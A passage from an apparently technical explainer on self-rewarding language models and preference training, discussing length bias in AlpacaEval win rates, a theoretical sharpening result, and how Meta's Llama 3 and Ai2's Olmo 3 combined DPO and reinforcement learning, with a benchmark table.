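The win rate doubled, and the model also became a slightly better judge, which can improve the pairs it supplies for the next round. But its judging improved mostly through the human-ranked scoring examples, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training added three points.

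The main reason to doubt the win rate is that the answers became 2.3 times as long, while GPT-4 was the judge and the benchmark did not yet correct for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. When they compared answers to 50 prompts blind, they agreed with GPT-4 that later versions were better, but human readers like long answers too. The model's GSM8K score fell, which suggests that it learned to present what it knew more fully but not to reason better.

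The pairs meet level 2, but the whole procedure just misses level 3 because a stronger model helped decide when to stop training. Anthropic's Claude 2, which scored well above the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, compared checkpoints every 200 steps for this purpose. There was again no PPO run.

Theory gives a reason to expect limits. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the current model gives it. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy, with the current model as the reference, gives

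$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 go to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round, and to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. The model gives its most probable answer more and more often, which helps if that answer is usually right and does damage if it isn't. The rounds add no new information. Yuan and colleagues' model wrote out a judgement instead of using its probabilities, so it could choose a different answer from its most probable one. This is useful if judging is easier than writing, as Swamy and colleagues argue.

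Later work has mostly tried to improve how the model judges answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics and has the model judge each step of a solution. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses scores from Llama 3 70B Instruct to build examples of judging, so it again relies on an outside judge.

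In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu and colleagues stopped using Mistral-7B as a judge because it had judged so poorly. Instead, they asked the model for one answer worth 10 out of 10 and another worth 3, and treated the first as the preferred answer. In later rounds they raised the lower target to 5 and then 9 to make the pairs harder. The model reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2. But it had first been trained on preferences from UltraFeedback, so GPT-4's rankings had already influenced what it wrote when asked for a good answer.

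Where a program can check the answer, as in Li's runs on GSM8K, the model doesn't need to judge at all.

### What developers chose at scale

Meta used DPO to train Llama 3, including the version with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also explored PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. Meta didn't publish the scores from this comparison or its PPO settings, so outsiders can't judge how well it had tuned PPO.

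Llama 3 is the most prominent case of DPO at the largest scale without a stronger model's rankings. Human annotators ranked the pairs of answers, which came mainly from the best models of the previous training round. The data therefore stayed close to what the current model would write, much as in semi-online DPO.

Meta also changed the standard DPO recipe by leaving formatting tokens out of the loss and taking steps to stop the probability of the chosen answers from falling. It used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 20 times Zephyr's, and the usual $\beta$ of 0.1. Its result therefore applies to a modified version of DPO trained on fresh human preferences over several rounds, not to one pass over an old public dataset.

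Ai2 later used both kinds of training in sequence. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes DPO followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps that order. For Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, Ai2 adopted Geng and colleagues' rule of preferring the larger model's answer, but the larger model was Qwen3-32B, a strong model, and the smaller was Qwen3-0.6B. These pairs fail level 1 for the 7B version of Olmo 3, and probably for the 32B version too, since Qwen3-32B beat the 32B version's SFT model on most tests.

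For Olmo 3, Ai2 paired Qwen3-32B's answers with much poorer ones because few open models reasoned at length, so it could not assemble the varied pool of models that a GPT-ranked dataset needs. More SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the pairs made it better. For the version that answers directly, Ai2 combined such pairs with pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 and found that each kind added to the gains from the other.

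The table follows Olmo 3 Think 32B through its training. AIME is a mathematics competition and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 17 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.2 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.7 |
| DPO | 70.7 | 81.9 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 71.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 72.5 | 83.5 | 89.0 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
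| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 78.1 | 83.3 | 93.8 | 69.1 | 76.3 |

In Olmo 3, DPO gave most of the improvement in programming and all of the improvement in chat, though the chat improvement later disappeared. Reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO helped most with instruction following, where DPO had lowered the score. Meta had found DPO better than PPO on the same instruction-following benchmark. The two results don't conflict, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning included prompts for which a program checked whether the model had followed the instructions.

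Ai2 also found that reinforcement learning gained more when it came after DPO than when it came directly after SFT. This supports using DPO as preparation, but the test didn't compare the two methods on the same preferences. Ai2 had made that comparison earlier, for Tülu 3, and DPO did slightly better.
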